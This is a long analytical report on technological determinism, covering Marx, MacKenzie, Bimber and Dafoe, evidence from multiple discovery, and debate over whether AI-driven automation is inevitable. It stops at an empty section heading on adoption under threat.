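# Technological determinism and the democratic control of technology

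## The question and its terms

Technological determinism is the view that technical change is largely autonomous and largely decides how societies are organised. Determinists expect inventions to arrive in roughly the same order and form whatever people want, and expect laws, jobs and customs to change in response. Their opponents argue that people and institutions decide which technologies to build and how to design them. Some also argue that a new technology should require the public's agreement.

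The best-known statement of determinism comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. He was attacking the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon for treating economic categories as eternal ideas, and argued that social arrangements are temporary and change along with the means of production. Nobody has summarized determinism better, but the line is shaky as history. *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie 1984) cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, since a central water-mill made it easier to extract dues from the peasants.

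### Two claims, separable

MacKenzie finds two claims in technological determinism, which this report calls the adaptation claim and the autonomy claim. The adaptation claim is that technical change is the most important cause of social change, so that society adapts to its machines. The autonomy claim is that technical change follows its own course and has no social causes. Full determinism needs both claims, because technical change can't be the prime mover if social causes drive it.

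The stirrup shows how the adaptation claim can be true when the autonomy claim is false. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, retell the historian Lynn White's theory that the stirrup produced feudalism. Before the stirrup, a horseman who swung his sword too hard was liable to fall off. With it he could fight at full force from the saddle, but this required long training, armour and war horses, and so a society organised to support a class of mounted warriors. If White was right, Frankish society adapted to the stirrup, but this doesn't establish why the Franks had stirrups. A king could have ordered them for his army, which would be consistent with White's theory but not with the autonomy claim.

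Now take Anglo-Saxon England where, as MacKenzie and Wajcman point out, the stirrup had no such effect before the Norman Conquest. If the device had simply drifted in from stable to stable, with nobody deciding on it, the autonomy claim would hold there and the adaptation claim would fail. (They regard White's account as a parable in any case. Feudalism also needed a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and land that rulers could seize and hand out.)

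They think determinism is partly right about society, since technology clearly affects how people live together, but mistaken about technology. Most of the debate has rightly been about autonomy. If the adaptation claim is true and the autonomy claim is false, the case for steering technology gets stronger, because people who will have to live with a machine's consequences have strong reason to choose it carefully.

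Writers also grade determinism by strength. Hard determinism gives human choice no real role, while soft determinism holds that technology constrains choice strongly but not wholly. In the literature on Karl Marx, Peter Stillman describes a hard reading, in which a given set of productive forces directly and uniquely causes a given set of laws and ideas, and a softer one, in which it does so only "in the last instance". Writers can classify the same argument differently. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power favours a more authoritarian state. The philosopher Hector MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, gives this as an example of the strong version, in which the technology requires and perpetuates a political order. MacKenzie and Wajcman read it softly, as a claim that reliance on plutonium might add to the pressure for state surveillance.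 They note that by 1999 the modest recycling of spent fuel had not led to any loss of civil liberties.

### How "determinist" became an accusation

The idea was respectable for a long time. In 1904 the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that machine work teaches workers to think in terms of impersonal cause and effect instead of custom and authority. He wrote that the machine "compels the adaptation of the workman to his work", not the reverse (quoted in the historian Leo Marx's *Technology*, 1997). From 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions come first and institutions adapt after a delay, which he called cultural lag. The term sounds neutral, but it implies that law and politics are running late. As late as 1967 the economist Robert Heilbroner opened an essay with the hand-mill line and argued that inventions follow a largely fixed sequence.

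Marxists were among those who turned against technological determinism. William Shaw's *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979) reported that commentators of almost every kind rejected the determinist reading of Karl Marx, and that Marxists who agreed on little else dismissed it as "vulgar". Shaw defended the reading but conceded that "productive-force determinism" would be a more accurate name, because Marx's "productive forces" include human skill and knowledge as well as machines. MacKenzie used this concession to argue that if skill and knowledge are among the forces, people make history at least as much as machines do.

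MacKenzie's better evidence comes from *Capital*, where Karl Marx's account of the factory puts the reorganization of work before the arrival of machinery, the opposite of what a determinist would expect. Impoverished artisans first became employees, working the same looms as before. Employers then gathered them under one roof and split up their tasks. Machinery came last, and employers used it to break the hold that skilled workers still had over production. MacKenzie also points out that "determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel. In that sense, much of the supposed determinism in Marx is a claim about the limits within which people act.

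Historians of technology then broadly rejected determinism. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx collected thirteen essays in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). According to the book's publisher, historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control. *Dilemmas of Determinism*, a later survey, says that scholars in those years took great pains to attack any and all determinist arguments. But Brian Martin, who reviewed the 1994 volume, concluded from it that determinism remained well entrenched in the wider culture, especially in the United States.

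The political scientist Allan Dafoe has complained that "technological determinism" is mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss a claim without examining it. When only opponents use a label, it usually comes to mean the weakest version of the view. MacIntyre, one of the few to defend determinism in print, doubts that anyone has ever held it in a pure form.

### A strict test and a sliding scale

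Bruce Bimber, also a political scientist, tried to define a pure form of technological determinism in papers from 1990 and 1994. In MacIntyre's summary, Bimber sets two requirements for any theory that goes by that name. It must be deterministic, holding that laws or physical conditions, not human will, fix the course of history. It must also be technological, holding that features of the technology itself determine that course. Bimber then tests three kinds of account against these requirements.

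- Norm-based accounts hold that modern societies have come to judge everything by efficiency and have let other standards go. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul is the usual example. Bimber rejects these accounts as insufficiently technological. The norms belong to people, who could in principle give them up.
- Unintended-consequences accounts hold that the side effects of inventions pile up until they set society's direction. Bimber finds these insufficiently deterministic. All human action has effects that nobody foresaw, and a failure of foresight is a different thing from necessity.
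- Law-based accounts (he calls them "nomological") hold that, given the present state of technology and the laws of nature, only one future course of social change is possible. A country that builds a railway will then need the telegraph, large steelworks, a pool of labour, banks and insurers, and the rest of its social history follows.

Only the law-based account passes. Bimber also confines "technology" to physical artefacts and the materials for making them. If the term included organisations, social factors would be among the causes of social change, and the theory would no longer be about technology. He sees no use in distinguishing hard from soft determinism. He thinks the law-based account is implausible as a theory of history and, according to The Frailest Thing's review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, wants scholars to drop the language of determinism altogether.

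Bimber's account is clear, but it settles the argument largely by definition. MacIntyre objects that a theory with only one possible future is close to a straw man, and that Bimber never says what mechanism would rule out the others. He offers a weaker account, in which technology might develop along many possible routes, by variation and selection, without anyone directing it. His example is a footpath that walkers keep open by using it, though each only wants to cross the field.

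Bimber's argument against Ellul also has a difficulty. It depends on the claim that a society could abandon the norm of efficiency if everyone agreed to. But people who fear that technology is out of control mostly fear that this agreement is necessary and can't be reached.

Dafoe has a milder definition, using "technological determinism" for claims that put relatively more emphasis on technology's autonomy and on its power to shape society. Theories then lie along a continuum, with social constructivism, the view that social groups decide what a technology becomes, towards one end and theories that leave people almost nothing to decide towards the other. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin reach a similar conclusion from the study of new media, treating technological and social determinism as a continuum, not a dichotomy.

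Dafoe adds that both sides may be right at different scales. A historian who follows one design team for five years will see arguments, accidents and choices, while one who compares continents over several centuries may see much the same technologies turning up everywhere. He explains this by military and economic competition, which narrows the choice. The milder definition makes almost anyone who thinks technology matters a determinist to some degree, so the label is not very informative until its user adds how much technology matters, over what period and by what mechanism. The milder definition still seems preferable, because almost no serious writer on the subject counts as a determinist under Bimber's test.

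Both definitions differ from the metaphysical thesis that every event, including every human decision, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. Someone can accept that thesis and still think that religion or class conflict caused most social change, including the development of machines. Someone can also believe in free will and think that thousands of free choices by rival firms produce an outcome that none of the firms can alter. MacIntyre leaves the metaphysics aside for this reason. Technological determinism raises a worry that physics will not settle, about agency, meaning how far people's purposes guide what happens.

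A fatalist thinks the outcome will happen whatever people do, whereas most determinists think it happens through what people do. In Shaw's reading of Karl Marx, for example, people are rational and don't want to lose the gains of better production, so they choose to overturn the property relations that stand in the way.

### What the word "technology" covers

This still leaves open what does the determining. "Technology" can mean a device (such as a steam engine), a method, or an entire system. Ellul's word *technique* refers to methods, and covers every procedure people choose for its efficiency, including propaganda and organisation as well as machinery.

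Leo Marx traces the history of the ambiguity in the word "technology". In seventeenth-century English the word meant a treatise on the practical arts, and through most of the nineteenth century it still referred mainly to a kind of book. Jacob Bigelow, a Boston physician, used it in something like the modern sense in lectures at Harvard in the 1820s, but it came into wide use only after the First World War. Karl Marx, who wrote at length about machinery, seldom if ever used it.

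Leo Marx argues that the older phrase, "the mechanic arts", suggested men with dirty hands at a workbench and no longer fitted what people saw around them. The locomotive was only a small part of a railway, which also included track, stations and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, a trained workforce that ran the trains day and night, and laws that standardised track gauges and time zones. The word "technology" was vague enough to cover all of this.

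The vagueness matters to determinism. If "the railway" means the locomotive, the adaptation claim looks weak, since an engine on its own does very little. The claim looks strong when the term covers the whole system, but only because it has become partly circular, since the companies, laws and skilled workforce that changed society are themselves part of society. Bimber was trying to avoid this circularity when he restricted technology to artefacts.

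Leo Marx thinks the word "technology" also does harm. In his example, "Technology is changing the way we live", an abstract noun takes an active verb and so appears to be an agent. He writes that this "surrogate agent" masks the human beings who are actually responsible, and that the result is passivity and fatalism. In *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider quotes a blunter version from 2010, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen". He sees the same habit of treating technology as an agent in talk of artificial intelligence, for instance in the hope that data centres will somehow solve a climate problem that politics has not. He advises students to avoid the word and name the particular thing or system they mean.

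That is good advice, but it does not refute determinism. The Frailest Thing replies that the large systems existed before anyone had a name for them, so grammar can't be the only source of the sense of lost control. Naming the directors of a railway company shows who was responsible for the line, but not whether they could have done otherwise when a competitor was surveying the next valley.

### Where the positions part

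Three questions divide the parties, and an answer to one does not dictate the answers to the others.

The most basic question is whether any inventor, firm, government or electorate can change technology's course. Historians' finding that technologies are social products bears on this question less directly than they tend to suppose. Like a market or an arms race, a technology may have entirely social causes and still be beyond the control of any group that wants to change it.

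Another question is whether resisting a technology can change its course, and what follows when people believe it can't. The historian Rosalind Williams, quoted by The Frailest Thing from the 1994 volume, held that "not machines but people create technological determinism", by believing in it and acting on that belief. MacKenzie and Wajcman fear that the belief turns attention from shaping technology to adapting to it. Taylor Dotson (2015) asks how citizens come to think certain technologies obligatory or unavoidable, and extends the worry about democracy to "permissionless innovation", a slogan under which companies launch products without asking first. The belief may help to make itself true, as these writers suggest, or it may be accurate, as determinists hold, in which case resistance mostly wastes effort. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological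 Change Driving History?* asks which warnings about a technology lead to concerted action. Its example is an October 2025 video lecture by the American senator Bernie Sanders, "AI could wipe out the working class", in which he never uses the term "technological determinism".

The last question is whether public choice would produce technology that suits people, which is a question of alignment. Researchers in artificial intelligence generally use "alignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. This report uses the word more broadly, for the fit between what a technical system does and what people value or need, so it applies equally to a dam or a payroll program. Public control and alignment do not always occur together. A market or a ministry might produce a good fit without consulting anyone, and a public with full control of a technology might choose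 one that it came to regret, or one that served the majority at the expense of everyone else.

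## The case that inventions follow a fixed course

The autonomy claim is easiest to defend if inventions arrive in an order that nobody chooses. Heilbroner (1967) argued cautiously in *Do Machines Make History?* that they do, with mills and factories in mind. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the case with far fewer reservations and apply it to artificial intelligence. All three are founders of Mechanize, a company trying to automate the whole economy.

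### Heilbroner and the steam-mill

Heilbroner believed that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage in a conquest of nature that has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society can't reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before it has used electricity. He limited this claim to societies that want to develop production technology, and admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

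His main evidence was that separate inventors often hit on the same thing at about the same time, as they would if they were all working along one frontier of knowledge. He also argued that technology advances without leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought technology was predictable in outline, and suggested that many scientists would be willing to say roughly what it could do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He thought this evidence made the idea plausible but fell well short of proving it.

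One of his footnotes is a bigger problem for his case than he noticed. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth, and asked how they could have arrived in such groups if inventions had no cause. That is a good argument that inventions have causes. But the obvious cause is social, since people wanted to fly and wanted fewer children, and 21 ways of flying don't look much like a single fixed course.

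Heilbroner then gave two reasons to expect technology to develop in a particular order. A society is limited by its knowledge, since it can't build what nobody in it understands, and by its material competence. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had difficulty fitting the piston. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes specialised firms and a lot of accumulated capital. Charles Babbage's calculating machine came before other industries could do this. These constraints explain well why the steam-mill could not have come before the hand-mill, but they don't explain why it had to come at all.

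In the second half of the essay, Heilbroner defended the adaptation claim. He argued that a technology needs a particular kind of workforce. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, needed craftsmen who could work at home and vary their hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to the machine's timetable. It also needed a different hierarchy, with managers over workers instead of a master over his men. He also argued that more intricate production needs more elaborate supervision.

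Heilbroner did not think this established all of Karl Marx's sentence. The Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. Heilbroner also repeated Gilfillan's warning about the typewriter. Engineers credited it with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Designers also take account of what workers know and what they cost, so a machine partly reflects the social relations around it. For these reasons he settled for a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly affects how production is organised and much less certainly affects anything else.

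Heilbroner also conceded that some societies put great effort into invention and others don't, and said that almost nobody knew why. Governments and markets influence its direction. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country for lack of official interest or demand. It succeeded in America, with government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Slave labour generally discouraged machinery. By the end, Heilbroner treated technology as a "mediating factor" that acts on society and is acted upon, rather than as the prime mover. He described determinism as the problem of a particular period, in which markets and science had released the forces of technical change while the means of controlling them were still rudimentary. His determinism was mild, since he thought it would remain a problem only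 until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues drop most of these concessions. They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare this process to a stream running into a valley, where people can put up barriers but the water eventually reaches the bottom.

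Proponents of the view that inventions follow a fixed course argue that each innovation rests on earlier ones. They call this structure the "tech tree", after the charts in strategy games that show which inventions unlock which others. For example, nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Proponents offer two observations as evidence that people discover this tree rather than design it.

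One piece of evidence that inventions follow a fixed course is multiple discovery, in which different people invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Inventions can also appear soon after they become feasible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

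Proponents also point out that isolated civilisations developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed apart from his own for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated agriculture, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional soldiers. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

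Another argument is that barriers only delay a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. On this view, nobody can suppress a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. The argument excludes nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to bring benefits.

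They think AI is such a technology, and that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so full automation is inevitable. They also think it is desirable, mainly because it would bring wealth and medical cures. The essay ends by advertising for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable".

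Inventions do depend on earlier ones, but this supports a fixed course less than it appears to. Craftsmen in Italy were grinding lenses for spectacles by about 1300, yet the telescope, an example Barnett and colleagues use, didn't arrive until 1608. Better glass and better grinding account for some of the gap, but three centuries is a long time between an invention and its most obvious prerequisite. Dependence on earlier inventions limits what inventors can do at a given time. To show that the future is fixed, Barnett and colleagues also need multiple discovery and convergence to be strong evidence.

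Luke Drago correctly points out in *Technocalvinism* that the argument also narrows as it proceeds. It begins with the claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later claims that only those with a decisive advantage are unstoppable. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist its users, so he too has a business on one side of this dispute. The narrower claim is more defensible, but it rests on rivalry between firms and states, and the tech tree adds little to it.

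### How common multiples are

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) gave the standard interpretation of multiple discovery, which is that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. William Ogburn, whose theory of cultural lag made him something of a determinist, had listed some 150 cases of multiple discovery with Dorothy Thomas in 1922. Merton noted that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself for centuries.

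Merton argued that multiples are the rule and that the exceptions, discoveries with only one author, are the ones that need explaining. He called these singletons. A singleton may be a discovery that others would also have made if somebody had not published it first. As the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, Merton thought scientists' anxiety about priority supported this, because people who hurry to publish evidently believe that someone else is close behind. The chemist Henry Cavendish provides a better test, since he left many of his findings unpublished. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, others made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

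This is good evidence against the idea that invention depends on lone geniuses. It is incomplete evidence for a fixed course, because Merton's conditions include attention to the problem. He said that social needs, developments within the science, or both may direct that attention. A society that never becomes interested in a problem doesn't meet the conditions, and the theory gives no reason why every society must become interested.

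Lists of famous cases also don't show how common multiples are. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for rivals to about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found them for 105, or 55 per cent. This count includes people who only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who patented a kind of transistor in 1926 and probably never built one. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The proportion varied little between kinds of invention, and the overall rate changed little over time. Potter tried to leave out copying, which is hard because copied work can look independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, began his work on vulcanised rubber with a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

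Rates of independent discovery are much lower in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole field rather than a list of triumphs. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of around 2.5 per cent over a project's life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, 2.9 per cent of the proteins had been worked out independently by more than one team. Formal disputes between American patent applicants over who invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of applications.

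Clancy explains the difference between the two sets of figures by the importance of the ideas. Researchers can often tell which problems matter, and many of them work on those. The proteins that several teams solved were cited 26 times each over five years, against 17 for the others. If the first discoverer drops an idea and someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of discovering it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10 per cent for an important idea, which would cut the chance of it going unpublished to 12 per cent. He concludes that only the main ideas in human knowledge are robust to such losses. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand.

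The count of multiples also rises when one describes inventions more broadly. The law professor Mark Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that Thomas Edison's contribution to the light bulb was a bamboo filament that worked better in a lamp already developed by William Sawyer and Albon Man. A count of inventors would therefore include many people for "the light bulb" but only Edison for the bamboo filament. Broader descriptions also produce more cases of convergence between civilisations.

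### What chance alone would produce

Multiples, in which two or more people independently invent the same thing, might be common even if no particular invention were inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with a thousand blindfolded people in an orchard, each of whom reaches up and takes hold of one of a thousand apples at random. Several people will take hold of the same apple in some cases, and many apples will be left untouched, though nothing about the chosen apples made it necessary for anyone to pick them.

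The hands follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. If possible inventions average *m* independent successes each, the probability that one has exactly *k* successes is *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. With an average of 1, the chance of no success is *e*^(−1), or about 37 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is the same. That leaves about 26 per cent with two or more. Observers see only the 63 per cent that somebody made, so the share of multiples among those is 26/63, or about 42 per cent.

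| Average successes per possible invention | No inventor | One inventor | Two or more | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

So even if two in five inventions are multiples, roughly the share Potter found among successes and near-successes, more than a third of possible inventions could still never appear. For only one in twenty to be missed by chance, 84 per cent of the inventions people made would have to be multiples.

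Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, reports testing Price's model in 1978. The model accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Simonton concluded that so many attempts fail completely that scientific and technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". Luck also seemed to matter too much for the theory of great genius to hold. In 1979 he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

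Simonton's result undermines the inference that an invention was inevitable because many people made it. But it does not establish that a third of possible inventions are lost for good. The 37 per cent comes from the model, since nobody can count inventions that were never made. The model also allows only one round of picking in the orchard, whereas inventors try again, usually with better tools. If the same odds applied afresh each time, three rounds would leave only 5 per cent of the apples on the tree. The model describes a limited period well, roughly the time between an invention's becoming possible and the news of it reaching other inventors. Over a longer period the determinist's position is stronger, provided that people keep looking.

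The model also assumes that every discovery is equally easy to make, which newer work disputes. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, and counted papers as multiples when they displaced the same predecessor. It found a long-tailed distribution rather than a Poisson one, with a few problems having very many discoverers. Li, Lin and Wu report the same pattern in Merton's list, which Simonton had thought the Poisson distribution fitted. They still side with Merton, because breakthroughs that come in groups seem to owe more to their circumstances than to a single mind.

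The long tail supports determinism less than this suggests. If a few problems attract many researchers, others attract hardly any, and for the same average number of successes this unevenness leaves more inventions unmade. Li and colleagues also studied only breakthroughs that happened, so their data can't show that none are missing. And displacing the same paper is a loose test of independence. For example, they credit the structure of DNA separately to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data.

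### Wheels, type and separated scientists

Convergence between isolated societies would be stronger evidence, because people who have never met can't copy one another. But there are few such societies. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had a zero, for example, but the Spanish one came from India by way of Arabic mathematics. Much of Eurasia and North Africa exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so comparing them with the Americas gives something close to a sample of two. A list of resemblances also leaves out the differences, such as the iron tools and ocean-going ships that the Spanish had in 1519 and the Aztecs did not.

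Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separated civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but, as far as anyone knows, never on carts. They had roads, including raised and paved Maya causeways, one of which ran almost straight from Coba for more than sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago objects that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. His archaeology comes from a popular blog, and llamas in the mountains of Peru are weak evidence about Mexico, but his point about wheelbarrows is harder to answer.

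The wheeled toys complicate the argument for both sides. They show that Mesoamericans invented the wheel on their own, as a believer in the tech tree would expect, but also that a society can have an invention for centuries and barely use it. Heilbroner had allowed for this when he distinguished a machine from its use as a technology, with Hero's steam engine as his example.

Movable type is a similar case. Chinese printers had it by the eleventh century, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg. But printing Chinese requires thousands of characters, and for most books it remained easier to carve each page into a block of wood. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and presses spread across the continent within decades. Europeans may have invented movable type independently, but its early effects in each region depended on the writing system.

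A determinist can answer that both societies wanted cheap copies and eventually got them, and that computers now typeset Chinese as easily as Latin script. Heilbroner made this argument more generally in a footnote. He thought scientific understanding had developed in a roughly parallel sequence in Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West, "provided that one looks to broad outlines and not to inner detail".

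Drago calls this kind of answer unfalsifiable. If a society lacks an invention, the determinist can always ask for more time, and if it never adopts one, the determinist can say that the advantage was not decisive. Drago is right about claims with no time limit, and right that later diffusion proves little. Mexico City has wheels today because the Spanish brought them, and nobody can tell what the Aztecs would have done in another thousand years.

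Wars offer a cleaner test, because they separate scientists who start with the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects with each year of fighting. Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that Americans hardly worked on, and when contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But Clancy found it far from clear that the reunion transformed mathematics as a whole. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them.

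All of this is consistent with inventions converging on the same broad course while differing in their details. How far it supports determinism depends on what belongs to the broad course. Heilbroner was confident in 1967 that the society of the computer would give us "the technician and the bureaucrat", and he was broadly right. But he could not say whether it would also give us the capitalist or the commissar, a difference that mattered a great deal to anyone who had to live in that society.

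Some critics put more weight on single decisions. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. Cases like his show that one person can change the course of history. They are weaker evidence about invention, since nothing Petrov did that night would have changed which technologies were possible or who was looking for them. His case is more relevant to how people use a technology once they have it.

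### From "someone will" to "so I may"

Arguments about inevitability often conflate three claims: a claim about discovery, that someone will invent a technology; a claim about societies, that everyone must adopt it; and a moral claim, that a person may therefore hasten it. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another.

Determinists' best evidence comes from discovery, at least for inventions that many people can see the value of. They have a good case about AI that can do most jobs, because many capable, well-funded people are working on it, and if any one company stopped, others would probably carry on.

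The claim that societies must adopt an invention needs a further premise. Mesoamericans had the wheel, Chinese printers had movable type and French gunsmiths had interchangeable parts, but none of them had to build an economy on these inventions. Barnett and colleagues supply the premise by arguing that any nation without advanced AI would quickly fall far behind. This argument rests on competitive pressure, so evidence that people have invented the same thing more than once does not affect its strength. It also assumes that societies will stay as bad at coordinating as they are now. Critics of the essay reply that people may get better at it, perhaps with AI's help, which recalls Heilbroner's view that weak public control of technology was specific to a period of history. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it does not yet amount to a plan, and better coordination might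 come too late to affect this technology.

Drago most dislikes the moral claim. He named "technocalvinism" after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved or damned, and he argues that believing technology is preordained absolves its builders of blame. He also thinks determinists act as if they doubted their own doctrine. Calvin preached, Karl Marx wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution he considered a law of history, and Mechanize advertises for engineers. This criticism is only partly fair. Like Marx's revolutionaries, a determinist can believe that an outcome will come about through people's efforts and still want to recruit them. Barnett and colleagues also don't explicitly claim to be blameless. They say that hastening automation is good because its benefits are so large.

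But an appeal to benefits is a separate argument, and inevitability is no substitute for it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts much of technological determinism but still rejects the conclusion. keller gives the example of the British Empire, which was going to break up sooner or later. Canada left slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, so how the breakup happened mattered enormously even if the breakup itself was inevitable. On this view, people who speed up automation should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity", because they leave everyone else less time to prepare.

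Barnett and colleagues say that barriers can delay a technology and that their own work can hasten it, so they already accept this objection's premise that people control the timing. If rivals would have built the same systems a month later, Mechanize bears little blame for the harm they do and deserves little credit for the cures. If its work brings full automation forward by several years, it shares responsibility for both. Those years could matter a good deal. Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years at about one in three. Mechanize answers that taxes, investments and charity would support people who could no longer live on their pay, but governments would need time to arrange that support.

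## The case that competition leaves no choice

Barnett and colleagues assume that a nation without advanced AI would soon fall far behind the others, and that no government would accept this. Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism describes how such pressure might act on technology in general. It holds that military and economic competition pushes societies onto similar technological paths, even societies whose people would have preferred a different one.

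### Selection among societies

The theory starts with societies that use different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways, for reasons that may have nothing to do with efficiency, such as religion or a guild's veto. These societies compete for territory, trade and skilled workers. Some arrangements make a society richer or better armed than its neighbours, who then lose wars and markets to it, or copy it. After enough time, most surviving societies have the stronger arrangement, whatever the original reasons for adopting it.

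This argument holds even if technology does not develop by itself and people choose freely. Suppose that a new technology is useful but unpleasant, and that any society that considers it has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If ten societies decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. For a hundred societies it is about 1 in 38,000, so at least one will almost certainly adopt the technology, even though all were free to refuse and most did. As Dafoe's point about scale implies, a historian who studied one of these societies closely would find a debate that could have gone either way.

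The first adopter then changes the position of everyone else. Suppose two societies have economies of equal size, and one adopts the technology and grows at 3 per cent a year while the other refuses and grows at 1 per cent. After 35 years the adopter's economy is twice as large as the refuser's. After a century it has grown 19-fold and the refuser's 2.7-fold, so it is about seven times as large. The refuser is richer than it was, but it may have a dangerous neighbour. If the adopter spends 2 per cent of its output on its army, the refuser has to spend 4 per cent of its own to match it after 35 years, and 14 per cent after a century.

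Societies that refuse a technology also come to matter less, even if none of them loses a war or later adopts it. Suppose that ten of a hundred societies with equal output adopt the technology and ninety refuse. If the two groups grow at the same rates as before, the ten adopters produce 10 per cent of the world's output at first, 44 per cent after a century and 85 per cent after two.

These examples assume that the technology alone causes the difference in growth, and that it does so for a century or more. Both assumptions favour the theory. If the technology adds only a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, the adopter ends the century about 10 per cent larger, and its neighbour can probably ignore the difference.

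Competition of this kind favours rich, well-armed societies, which aren't necessarily the best ones to live in. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people from the same land, and farmers spread across most of Europe, displacing the foragers. Dafoe's theory can therefore explain how a technology might spread against the wishes of most of the people it affects. He treats it as a special case of a general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also covers the cases that social constructivists describe. In those cases, customers or professional bodies might do the selecting instead of rival armies.

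### Adoption under threat

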